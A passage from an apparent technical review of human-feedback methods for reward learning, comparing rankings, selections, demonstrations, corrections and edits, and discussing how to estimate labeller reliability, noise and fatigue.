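Ranking needs the fewest answers, but selection takes four minutes less in total. That difference is too small to rely on, since the two methods would take the same time if each ranking took 16.0 seconds instead of 17.3. Compared with labels, ranking cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%.

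The advantage of both forms over labels is much larger, but it depends on a time of 4.37 seconds per label, which the paper doesn't explain. That time may be an extrapolation, because it matches the average of the two fitted lines for a "list" of one word (4.64 and 4.09 seconds). The totals also combine real people's times with simulated answers. The simulation doesn't account for people getting tired, or taking less care when they rank four words than when they label one.

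### The best length by information rate

The team's own method is to choose the form with the highest information rate. Ranking has a higher rate than selection at every list length. The rate for ranking rises up to ten words, the longest list considered, while the rate for selection peaks at three. The method therefore uses rankings of ten words, and the paper reports that this cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labels.

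At four words, ranking has the higher information rate, but selection reaches 75% accuracy sooner. These results may disagree because the first measures bits about the boundary and the second measures correctly classified words. The estimated gain also depends on a response model whose noise has a different shape from the noise in the simulation.

A rough calculation shows why the two forms behave so differently as the list grows. It estimates the information gained per minute by dividing the number of separate comparisons each reply is worth, when items are close, by the measured time per reply.

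| Words | Selection | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 19.4 |

A pick can't be worth more than two comparisons, so adding words beyond the first few mostly adds reading time. With a ranking, each new word adds value almost in proportion to the time it takes. The calculation ignores the positive and negative labels, which favour ranking because placing the bar labels every word, while a pick labels only one. This may be why the paper puts ranking ahead even for short lists.

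The choice of ten words is uncertain because nobody in the study ranked more than eight. The team also tried a formula in which ranking time grows with the square of the list length. It fitted significantly worse than the straight line, but explained almost as much of the variation (36% against 37%). It predicts that ranking ten words takes 52 seconds, compared with 44 for the straight line, and with its times the rough calculation peaks at seven or eight words.

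The interface also matters, because a different layout could make either form faster. People in the study had to arrange the words on a screen and then move a bar. When the researchers used a different set of response times, the best question became a selection from just two words.

The ratios between the forms' information gains stayed nearly constant throughout learning and across runs. The team could therefore estimate them from a few early calculations and stick with one form, so choosing once after a pilot would have worked just as well as choosing again at every step. (In Jeon's simulation, by contrast, the best form changed from demonstrations to comparisons.) The ratios depend on the labellers, however, because longer lists yield more information when people can reliably tell similar items apart.

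### Ranking several chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer can take minutes to read, much longer than a single word. If reading took up all of a labeller's time, comparing two new answers would yield one comparison for two readings. Ranking four close answers would yield the equivalent of 3.8 comparisons for four readings, nearly twice as much per reading. Picking only the best of the four would yield the equivalent of 1.5 comparisons, less per reading than comparing pairs. A labeller who has read four long answers should therefore usually be asked for more than the best one.

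The InstructGPT team gave labellers between four and nine answers to rank, then split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that, if people follow the Plackett–Luce model and rewards are linear, training on the split pairs and training on the whole ranking both arrive at the right values. With plenty of data, using the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. When the answers are close in quality, though, splitting loses only about 6% of the information with four answers and 12% with nine.

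Splitting a ranking into pairs does more harm when a system needs to estimate its own uncertainty. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but when the answers are close it gives about as much information as 12 separate comparisons. A system that counts all 36 as separate will be far too confident and will overestimate how much it would learn from the next ranking. The InstructGPT team had a related problem in training. When it shuffled the pairs into one large data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the team kept all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step.

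Some developers train on whole rankings. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early open chatbots Starling 7B and 34B used a training penalty based on the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies that model to robot learning, with rankings from a vision-language model instead of people. But *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that few public data sets keep full rankings, and that developers often ask only for the best or worst few answers, or for answers sorted into quality tiers.

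### How much people can handle

Zhu's paper cites earlier research that advises asking people about no more than seven options, because people can hold only so much in mind. That limit may be too high for long texts. There is little direct evidence on how tiring it is to rank chatbot answers. In a study of trust in chatbots, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people who saw many answers to a question didn't report a significantly higher mental workload than people who saw one. But these people didn't have to rank the answers, and the researchers suspect they may not have read them all closely.

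The best evidence on ranking texts comes from *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022). The 360 participants were each assigned one of six interfaces and judged either summaries of news articles or colour adjustments to photographs. After each round, the system used their feedback to propose new summaries or colours. Ranking a list took longer per round than comparing a pair, but in the summary task it took no longer per item. However, plain rankings didn't clearly improve the results.

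The researchers recommend a hybrid in which people rank items by placing them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". This also records how far apart the items are and links one round to the next. They report that users seemed to like the hybrid's proposals best in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photographs. For summaries, however, the hybrid was not significantly better than plain rankings, and pairs appear to have done better than the hybrid in the figures.

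Images are easier to judge several at a time, since a person can take them in at a glance. *K-Sort Arena* (2024) evaluates image and video generators by asking people to rank the outputs of several models at once. Its evidence that this is more efficient than comparing pairs comes from simulations.

### Comparing whole groups

Another way to judge many items is to sort them into two groups and say which group is better. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface for doing this with video clips of simulated robots. A circular chart places similar clips together, and the user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and picks the better group. The program then converts this choice into comparisons between pairs of clips, one from each group. At first it used every possible pair,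 but robots trained on these often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so it now uses only as many pairs as the larger group has clips.

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary comparisons, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. The robots also scored higher on average with the group interface, 1,043 compared with 648, but with ten people the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one of the best performers called it more mentally demanding.

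The extra preferences are less useful than the same number of ordinary comparisons, because the program derived several of them from the same verdict. In the team's simulations, when an algorithm chose the groups, the group method collected about three times as many preferences as ordinary comparisons and trained somewhat better robots on average. When the team limited both methods to the same number of preferences, the group method did significantly worse, with an average standardised score of 0.00 against 0.58 for ordinary comparisons.

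A simulated user who chose groups to range from very bad to very good behaviour scored 0.92 with the same number of preferences. That user could see the clips' true scores, which a real person can only guess. In the study with real people, participants chose their own groups about a third of the time and otherwise mostly followed the program's suggestions.

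## Demonstrations, corrections and other richer answers

A labeller who compares, rates or ranks can only judge what the system has produced. If a chatbot writes nine wrong answers, a ranking shows which is least wrong, but the data contain no right answer. A labeller who writes an answer or repairs a bad one can supply an option the system didn't produce.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must get past a rug to reach a goal. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, the choice shows how the person feels about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot can also infer that the goal matters, because the person could have stopped anywhere. A correction falls in between. Someone who pushes the robot's planned path off the rug shows that they want the rug left alone,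 but not that the goal matters, because every path they could have made this way still ends there.

### How much an edit reveals

A chatbot answer might have two faults, a wrong explanation and a cold tone. In this example, two hypotheses about the labeller's values are equally likely. Under "accuracy matters", fixing the explanation is worth 2 points and warming the tone is worth nothing. Under "friendliness matters", these values are swapped. The labeller may make one edit or leave the answer alone, and β is 1. By the Boltzmann formula, the labeller makes the edit they value with probability 0.79 and chooses each of the other two options with probability 0.11. The expected information gain is 0.42 bits.

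If the system had generated both edited versions itself and the person had picked the better one, the expected information gain would have been 0.47 bits, probably in less time. So the advantage of an edit is that the system doesn't need to identify in advance which versions are worth comparing, not that an edit is inherently more informative than a good comparison.

Developers lose much of this information if they store the edit as a plain comparison with the original. If the labeller fixes the explanation, a plain comparison raises the probability of "accuracy matters" from 50% to 64%. The full formula, which also accounts for the labeller leaving the tone unchanged, raises it to 88%.

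However, the full formula needs a model of how people choose what to edit. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) reviews how people correct the outlines that programs draw in images, and warns against treating unchanged regions as approved. A person may leave a region alone because they never looked at it, missed the error, or didn't think it worth fixing. An editor may leave a sentence unchanged for the same reasons.

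Imperfect corrections can still be useful. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), five people trained a two-armed Baxter robot for grocery checkout tasks by re-ranking its proposed movements and physically adjusting its arm. They needed an average of three re-rankings and two adjustments per task.

### Six forms with simulated labellers

The broadest comparison of feedback forms is a 2025 experiment by Metz and colleagues, which covered ten simulated tasks: six in which a body has to walk, run or swim, one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. A program used each task's built-in score to produce six forms of feedback.

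| Form | How the program produced it |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | Divided the range of scores into ten equal bands and gave each clip a 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Chose the clip with the higher score, skipping near-ties |
| Demonstration | Let expert agents act from the clip's starting point and kept the best attempt |
| Correction | Paired that same attempt with the clip it improved on |
| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave each group its average score |
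| Comparison of descriptions | Chose the group with the higher average |

The team produced 10,000 answers in each form, mostly about clips of up to 50 steps. It trained a reward model on each form and then trained a new agent with each reward model, repeating the process with five data sets.

With error-free feedback, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks, which the team concludes challenges the assumption that comparisons are superior. On three tasks, some forms produced agents as good as the experts. On others, including swimming and a four-legged walker called Ant, agents trained on any form of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true score.

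The success of descriptions is weak evidence of what people could provide. A rating summarizes 50 steps as one of ten levels, while each description gives the reward model the exact average score for a small cluster of moments. In the walking tasks, such a cluster is a list of joint positions, speeds and forces, which nobody could score by eye. Metz and colleagues also say that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

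Comparisons also still worked relatively well when the team reduced the number of answers, while ratings and descriptions did noticeably worse. This test may be unfair to descriptions, because the team removed groups at random instead of making fewer, broader ones.

### Adding errors and combining forms

The team then added random errors of roughly comparable size to every form of feedback. These errors flipped comparisons of similar clips most often, as human errors probably would. For demonstrations, the program added random noise to the recorded positions and actions.

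Errors weakened the correlation between the learned and true scores most for ratings and comparisons, and less for descriptions. Demonstrations had a lower correlation even without errors, but errors reduced it less. However, the correlation poorly predicted how well the final agent performed. On a humanoid walking task, reward models trained on demonstrations correlated poorly with the true score but still produced nearly expert agents. On the Ant task, reward models with high correlations produced mediocre agents. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors kept the reward model from separating nearly identical clips too sharply.

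The team combined the forms by averaging the six reward models' predictions, in one version giving more weight to the models that seemed more certain. The combination matched the best single form on HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single form on Walker2d. In an earlier trial on the running task, every pair of forms that excluded corrections beat both of its members. Corrections were the weakest single form there, and including them usually made the combination worse. Choosing which forms to combine therefore seems to matter more than having many. Even where the full combination matched the best single form, it used about six times as many answers.

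The biggest omission is the time people need to give each kind of feedback. The researchers count 10,000 demonstrations as equal to 10,000 comparisons, but the demonstrations would take 167 hours at a minute each, and the comparisons would take 28 hours at ten seconds each. The experiment also leaves out the skill needed to give a demonstration. The demonstrators were agents trained for up to two million steps, and hardly anyone could steer a simulated humanoid joint by joint. The simulated raters all used the rating scale the same way, never got tired and made only random errors. The researchers recommend fitting the simulation to measurements of real people, and they leave language models to future work.

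### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

A common rule of thumb is to begin with demonstrations and refine with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues recount that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) did this for Atari games and Palan and colleagues (2019) for robot motion. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2022) developed the robotics version further, and using both forms made learning faster and more accurate, according to *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025). InstructGPT followed the same order but did not use the demonstrations to train its reward model.

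Ibarz's and Palan's teams set the order by hand, while Jeon and colleagues tested whether a program would select the same order. They built eight maps of 25 by 25 coloured squares, four for learning and four for testing. The unknown reward consisted of three weights, one each for red, green and blue. At each step, the program could select either a demonstration of the best route between two points or a comparison of two routes. The simulated labeller never made a mistake, so each answer eliminated every set of weights that contradicted it. The program made ten queries, and the team averaged the results over 50 different true rewards.

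Demonstrations eliminated many possibilities at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons eliminated them more slowly but eventually ruled out more. When the program could use both, it chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. Its losses on the test maps were smaller than with demonstrations alone, and it needed fewer questions than with comparisons alone.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rewards, and 16 routes are each the best under 64 of them. A perfect demonstration identifies the best route, which gives 4 bits and leaves 64 possible rewards. A second demonstration of the same trip adds no information, because all 64 lead to the same route. A comparison gives at most 1 bit, but it can include routes that are not the best under any reward, so it can still distinguish between the remaining 64. If each comparison halves them, six are enough to identify the reward.

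The example also shows the weakness of the rule. One demonstration gives as much information as four perfect comparisons, so if it takes more than four times as long as a comparison, comparisons are the better choice from the start. Jeon's program did not account for how long each type of feedback takes. It also judged demonstrations by how many possibilities they would leave on average and comparisons by how many they would leave in the worst case, which slightly favours demonstrations. The labeller in the example was perfect, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can become more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes.

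People's behaviour gives the rule some support. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) let participants choose how to teach a robot arm. When the robot's behaviour was still far from the task after two demonstrations, participants kept demonstrating the whole movement. Correcting part of a movement makes sense only once the rest is roughly right.

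### How hard people find each form

Researchers often assume that comparisons are easy and demonstrations hard. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 144 people recruited online. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs. Everyone gave five answers in each of four forms: demonstrating, approving with a thumbs up or down, comparing two attempts, and marking the best part of one attempt. (For captions, marking meant selecting the parts of the photograph that best justified the caption.)

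| | Spacecraft | Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowest form | Marking, then comparing | Marking |
| Most mental effort, by people's own account | Marking | Marking |
| Most confidence in the answers | Demonstrating and approving | Demonstrating |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, approving, marking | Approving, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

For the spacecraft, comparing took longer than demonstrating, presumably because people had to watch two flights to compare but fly only one to demonstrate. But these demonstrations were very easy, since the spacecraft had four controls and a caption was a single word. Writing a good answer to a medical question is harder. The study also measured confidence rather than quality, so people may have felt confident even when they demonstrated bad landings.

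Even the measures of effort conflicted. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were supposed to indicate a heavy mental load. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking, even though they called it the hardest form. The researchers think slower tasks may have left people more time to watch the circle.

Demonstrations are more tiring when they involve moving a real machine. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who guided a robot by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 3.8 for people who answered comparisons. Each group had only 12 people, and the demonstration figures came from an earlier study.

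Free comments may be less of a burden than comparisons. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants watched videos of a robot and gave feedback through a questionnaire, through comparisons, or in their own words. They found free comments less demanding than comparisons on every part of the workload questionnaire. The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, so a system that relies on them needs a way to interpret very uneven replies.

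### When people can choose

Beierling and colleagues studied how people without robotics experience teach a robot arm to play minigolf when they can give several forms of feedback. Fifteen people could only compare two swings, choosing one, both or neither. Another 18 could also mark a swing as a model to follow or a mistake to avoid, save a swing and return to it later, adjust the speed and the amount of experimentation, or demonstrate a swing by moving the arm. Everyone judged 40 pairs of swings.

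The median number of successful shots was 5 with preferences alone and 26.5 with the extra controls. The first success also came sooner with the extra controls, after an average of 18 swings instead of 35, although the difference was not statistically significant. People with the extra controls were more satisfied, rating the system 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 from people who gave only preferences.

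Demonstrations can't explain much of this gain, because the participants, who were beginners, used them so rarely (n = 2) that the researchers left them out of the analysis of preferences. The researchers, who were experts, had taught the task in fewer than 20 swings with a strategy that included demonstrations. The gain probably came from the controls that took less effort, though it's unclear which ones, since everyone in the second group had all of them. The study also held the number of swings equal but not people's time, and using more controls may have taken longer.

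### Timing corrections

Counting clicks or corrected items is a risky way to measure effort, though researchers who study corrections often do it. In one study described in Sporring's review, people improved an outline over three rounds, with up to four clicks in each. They took about four seconds to look at an outline and decide that it needed no clicks, which would count as no work if effort were measured in clicks. Rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find.

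Simulated corrections can also understate how many corrections a method needs. One team built a simulator from 475,544 real clicks, and it needed 5% to 29% more clicks than conventional simulators to reach the same quality of outline.

Studies that record time have more mixed results. In one, a physician outlined hearts in 933 scans with the help of a program that learned from each correction. The last ten scans took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, but by then the program had already learned from hundreds of corrected scans. In another study, two annotators spent equal time correcting a program's output and labelling images in full. Programs trained on the corrections explained 80% of the variation in measurements from new images, compared with 75% for programs trained on the full labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

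A correction can also serve as both finished work and training data, and the better tool for one may be worse for the other. Sporring describes a test in which five people outlined cell clusters with two programs, taking 0.7 seconds per object with each. One program gave slightly less accurate outlines (0.72 against 0.76) but did better on new images after training (0.51 against 0.42).

### Edits and highlights in text

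An edited chatbot answer has the same two uses, since the developer can send it to the user as well as train on it. The choice of form depends on how much time the edit adds to the reading. In the study of long answers described earlier, a comparison took about seven minutes, and marking passages added little. If a labeller then spent three minutes rewriting a bad passage, the task would take 43% longer, so the comparison and rewrite together would have to provide at least 43% more information than the comparison alone to be worth the time.

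Editing an answer also takes more knowledge than judging it. A labeller may suspect that dry fridge air is a poor explanation for stale bread without knowing anything about starch. If asked for a correction, they might replace one wrong explanation with another, and the developers would then train the reward model to prefer the new mistake. Highlighting the doubtful sentence lets the labeller report the problem without knowing the right explanation.

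## Measuring how reliable a labeller is in each form

Each form of feedback needs its own β because the same person can be good at spotting mistakes and bad at correcting them. Developers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every form. Ghosal and colleagues studied the problems this causes and how to measure β instead.

### Calibrating on a known reward

Developers can't work out β from ordinary answers, because the formula contains only β multiplied by a difference in value. A labeller who values A two points above B and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like one who values A one point above B and has a β of 2. Kaufmann and colleagues note that separating β from the difference in value requires a calibration reward, which is a set of values the developers already know.

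Ghosal's team used a grid of coloured squares, where each colour is worth a set number of points. During calibration, the labeller is told the points and answers as if those were their own values. β is then the only unknown, so the program picks the β that makes the recorded answers most probable. For example, if someone compares 20 pairs of routes that are all one point apart and picks the better route 16 times, the best-fitting β is ln(16/4), or about 1.39.

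The team collected five answers for each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards, separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In an emergency stop, a person sees the robot's planned route and picks the point where it should halt. The team then used the fitted β to learn an unknown reward from five more answers. In simulations, the fitted β worked about as well as the true β, and clearly better than a default of 1 when the labeller made many mistakes.

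Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of β. With twenty comparisons, the standard error is at least a third of β, and reducing it to a tenth of β takes about 230 comparisons. These figures assume ideal questions, which the labeller gets right about 92% of the time. Other questions are less informative, because the labeller almost never gets much easier pairs wrong and answers to near-ties are close to coin tosses at any plausible β. Demonstrations can give a more precise estimate, because each one contains many separate moves.

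### Why overestimates do more harm

Three short proofs in the paper explain why overestimating β did so much more damage in the simulations than underestimating it.

According to the paper, if the labeller never makes a mistake, the true values fit the answers at least as well as any others, whatever β the system assumes, so underestimating β doesn't mislead it. The proof is missing a condition. If one hypothesis puts A one point above B and another puts it two points above, a perfect labeller picks A either way, and the formula scores the two-point hypothesis as the better fit even when it is false. That error is fairly harmless, since A is better under both hypotheses.

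A higher assumed β also makes the system more confident. At a β of zero, the system ignores the answers. In the earlier example with two items and two hypotheses, one click raises the probability of the favoured hypothesis from 50% to 73% at a β of 1, and to 99.3% at a β of 5.

Overestimating β is dangerous when the labeller makes a mistake. The probability that the system assigns to a wrong answer under the true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the chosen option is one point worse than the best one, that probability is at most 0.37 at a β of 1 and 0.007 at a β of 5. A system that assumes a β of 5 therefore treats a single mistake as almost conclusive evidence against the true values. If the system underestimates β, correct answers still move it in the right direction, but too weakly, and more answers can make up for that.

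However, underestimating β made the estimated points for each colour less accurate, though it hardly affected the routes the system chose.

### No form is best at every β

Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes, and Ghosal's team found that this holds even when β is the same for both. One might expect demonstrations to be the most informative form whenever a labeller is equally reliable in all of them, because a demonstrator chooses among all possible behaviours.

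For example, suppose there are sixteen options and four equally likely hypotheses about their values. Under each hypothesis, a different option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, so four options are candidates and the other twelve are irrelevant. The system can let the labeller choose freely among all sixteen, as in a demonstration, or ask them to compare two candidates.

| β | Free choice among sixteen | Comparison of two candidates |
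| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.055 bits | 0.080 bits |
| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits |

At a β of 1, a labeller choosing freely picks an irrelevant option 68% of the time. Such a choice teaches the system nothing, because it is equally likely under every hypothesis. The comparison leaves those options out. At a β of 5, a labeller choosing freely picks them only 7% of the time, whereas the comparison can never yield more than 0.5 bits on average, because half the time neither of its two candidates is the one the labeller values. The two forms are equally informative at a β of about 1.6.

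Now suppose the labeller has a β of 1 for free choices and 5 for comparisons, but the system assumes 5 for both. It will request a free choice, which it calculates will yield 1.69 bits, although a comparison would actually yield over eight times as much information as a free choice. Because the system will also give the reply too much weight, its predictions will be 0.59 bits worse on average, by the logarithmic score used earlier, than if it hadn't asked.

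Ghosal's team simulated a similar mismatch, with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The system used either the true values or a default of 1, and the team varied this separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. Using the true values was particularly important for choosing questions. A system that did so asked for comparisons, and interpreting them with a β of 1 instead of 10 only underestimated the labeller's reliability.

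In another test, the default β was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The system mostly asked for demonstrations even with the wrong β, so β mattered more for interpreting the demonstrations than for choosing which form to ask for. Guessing a low β is therefore sensible when interpreting answers, but using the same low guess for every form can hide which form is best.

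### A test with seven people

The team repeated the experiment with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, spread over five known rewards. The team deliberately made demonstrating awkward by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour. The team tested each reward using a β fitted to the answers for the other four.

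The fitted β beat the default of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a system that chose between the two forms (p = 0.0001). For comparisons, where people made few mistakes, there was no significant difference (p = 0.34). These p-values are probably too small, because the analysis seems to treat 35 trials from seven people as independent. Practice may also have made the comparisons more reliable, because they always came last. Because the researchers designed the difficulty into the experiment, it shows that fitting β helps when one form is much harder than another, but not how often this happens.

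### Errors that β can't describe

A low β describes answers that scatter around the best option. People also consistently err in one direction. Ghosal's team simulated some labellers who were short-sighted, some who fixated on the most intense moments, and some who were too optimistic or pessimistic about where a move would lead.

Fitting β helped when a labeller was biased by short-sightedness or fixation. The team measured regret, which is 0 for a system that knows the true reward and 1 for one that acts at random. When a labeller had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a system that knew exactly how the labeller was biased.

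Fitting β didn't help when the labeller had an optimism bias. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to the next, so a value from calibration didn't carry over to the real task. When the bias was strong, all the rewards explained the labeller's behaviour about equally badly.

Changing the form of feedback may work where changing β doesn't. For example, misjudging where a move will lead affects how a person steers through the grid, but not how they compare two finished routes.

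### Asking the same question twice

Developers can't make a labeller value one explanation of why bread goes stale at 3.7 points and another at 2.2. Without known values, they can still estimate how reliable one form is relative to another by setting β to 1 for comparisons and expressing the other form's β as a multiple of that. This works if the same people judge the same items and want the same things in both forms. If they reward accuracy in one form and friendliness in the other, the mismatch will look like noise.

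A direct way to measure noise is to repeat questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. This figure was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few repeats, that gap could be chance.

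If a labeller picks the better answer with probability p each time, two independent replies match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% implies that p is 0.80 and β times the difference in value is about 1.4. Both figures are rough averages over easy and hard pairs, and they may be too low because a switch to "about the same" seems to have counted as a mismatch.

For ratings, the equivalent is half the average squared difference between the two scores, which estimates the noise variance of a single score. The rate of exact matches is a poor guide because it depends on how fine the scale is. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a labeller who graded visibility in photographs changed 54% of the labels three months later. But among photographs that got a visibility grade both times, 94% of the grades stayed within one step.

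Repeats can make a labeller look better than they are. People may remember their first answer, and someone who always picks the longer text will be perfectly consistent. People also learn between repeats, which can make them look worse than they are. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the paper points out that perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence.

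Labellers sometimes score inconsistently because they have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at identical chatbot answers that the same person had scored more than once. One labeller gave a stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases where such scores differed by at least 15 points and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a stable opinion. In such cases, it would be wrong to attribute a low β to the labeller, because the inconsistency comes from asking a pointless question.

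### Experts and agreed answers

Many companies have an expert check a sample of each labeller's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with repeats, using a model in which the labeller answers carefully a share η of the time and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(two replies by the same labeller match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2
P(labeller and expert match) = 1/2 + ηc/2

Here δ allows for the fact that even careful answers can change, and c is large only when most questions have a clear answer that the labeller and the expert both see. In three of the four data sets examined, most pairs were close calls, and even an ideal expert check would have needed 100 to 500 items per labeller. Real differences in taste reduce c further, so the expert may mistake an unusual preference for carelessness.

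Repeats avoid that problem because each labeller is compared with themselves, but they can't separate η from δ. A match rate of 90% could equally come from a labeller who is careful 80% of the time and never changes their mind, or from one who is always careful but has a δ of 0.2. The model also uses the same δ for every pair, though careful people presumably change their minds more often about close calls. Repeats may therefore have less of an advantage on ambiguous data than the paper suggests.

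Another option is to hide questions with agreed answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like normal work. Their method picks the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and they suggest having experts filter the list. When they took the 10% of pairs on which the reward model was most confident, it agreed with the human label on over 90% of them in most of the six data sets.

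In a test with 90 people, failing a hidden question was a better sign of poor work elsewhere than failing an obvious check that told people which option to select. But a labeller can also fail a hidden question because the reward model is wrong, or because they hold a minority view on something that only looked settled.

Questions this easy mostly detect people who aren't reading. If two answers are four points apart, a labeller with a β of 1 picks the worse one 1.8% of the time, and a labeller with a β of 2 almost never does. Both would probably get 20 such questions right, though they would perform quite differently on close pairs. Golden questions are better suited to another noise model that Kaufmann's survey describes, in which labellers follow the usual formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. These labellers get even the most obvious question wrong 5% of the time.

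### Agreement between labellers

If several people judge the same items, developers can estimate the items' values and each labeller's reliability together. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes several models that do this. One of them, Crowd-BT, allows for labellers who report some pairs the wrong way round. Others give each labeller their own β, which can be negative for someone who consistently picks the worse item. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that when β can be negative, reversing every labeller's β and every item's value at once fits the data equally well. Developers therefore have to make a further assumption, such as that most labellers are trying to help.

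The larger problem is that labellers can want different things. Suppose 70% of labellers always choose the more accurate answer and 30% always choose the friendlier one. On pairs where these differ, two randomly chosen labellers agree 58% of the time, the same rate as if they all wanted the same thing but each made mistakes 30% of the time. A model that assumes shared values will estimate the same noise in both cases, and may give the consistent minority low reliability scores.

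Repeated items can distinguish these cases, because the first group would give the same answer every time and the second group only 58% of the time. In real data, self-agreement is usually higher than agreement between people, so some of the disagreement between labellers is stable. Self-agreement was 0.44 in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, against about 0.32 between people, and Kreutzer's translation students showed a similar gap in both ratings and comparisons.

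Labellers with the same values can still disagree consistently. As Ghafouri's team points out, one person may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines, which developers should fix, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience, which they should record. Asking the same labeller a question again doesn't show which kind of disagreement it is.

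The right β depends on whose values the system is learning. If it is learning one user's preferences, β should reflect how consistent that user is. If it is learning a population's average preference from one answer per person, differences between people should count as noise too, because they limit how much each answer reveals about the average.

Dropping inconsistent labellers can also change the result. Ghafouri's team studied PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the labellers gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The higher ratings may partly explain the consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who filters labellers for reliability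 could unintentionally end up with a stricter chatbot.

### Fatigue

A single β assumes that the labeller stays equally reliable throughout. Researchers who study choices in surveys have tested this assumption most thoroughly. They call β the "scale" and estimate it separately for each position in the questionnaire, with the first position set to 1. Bradley and Daly (1994) found that the scale fell over a series of up to 16 choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, examined several surveys that shuffled the order of the questions and found no clear decline in scale. Some of the studies they review found that people became more consistent over the first six to ten questions and less consistent afterwards.

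Results from other surveys are just as mixed. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that noise grew towards the end. *Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses, found a small change over 12 questions, which could reflect fatigue, clearer preferences or strategy. The primer *Discrete choice experiments* says that noise may rise as a survey approaches 20 questions but can also be high in the first few.

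Chatbot labellers often work for much longer than that. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled texts in successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. Working faster isn't enough to show fatigue, though, because the people in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* also sped up while agreement between them barely changed.

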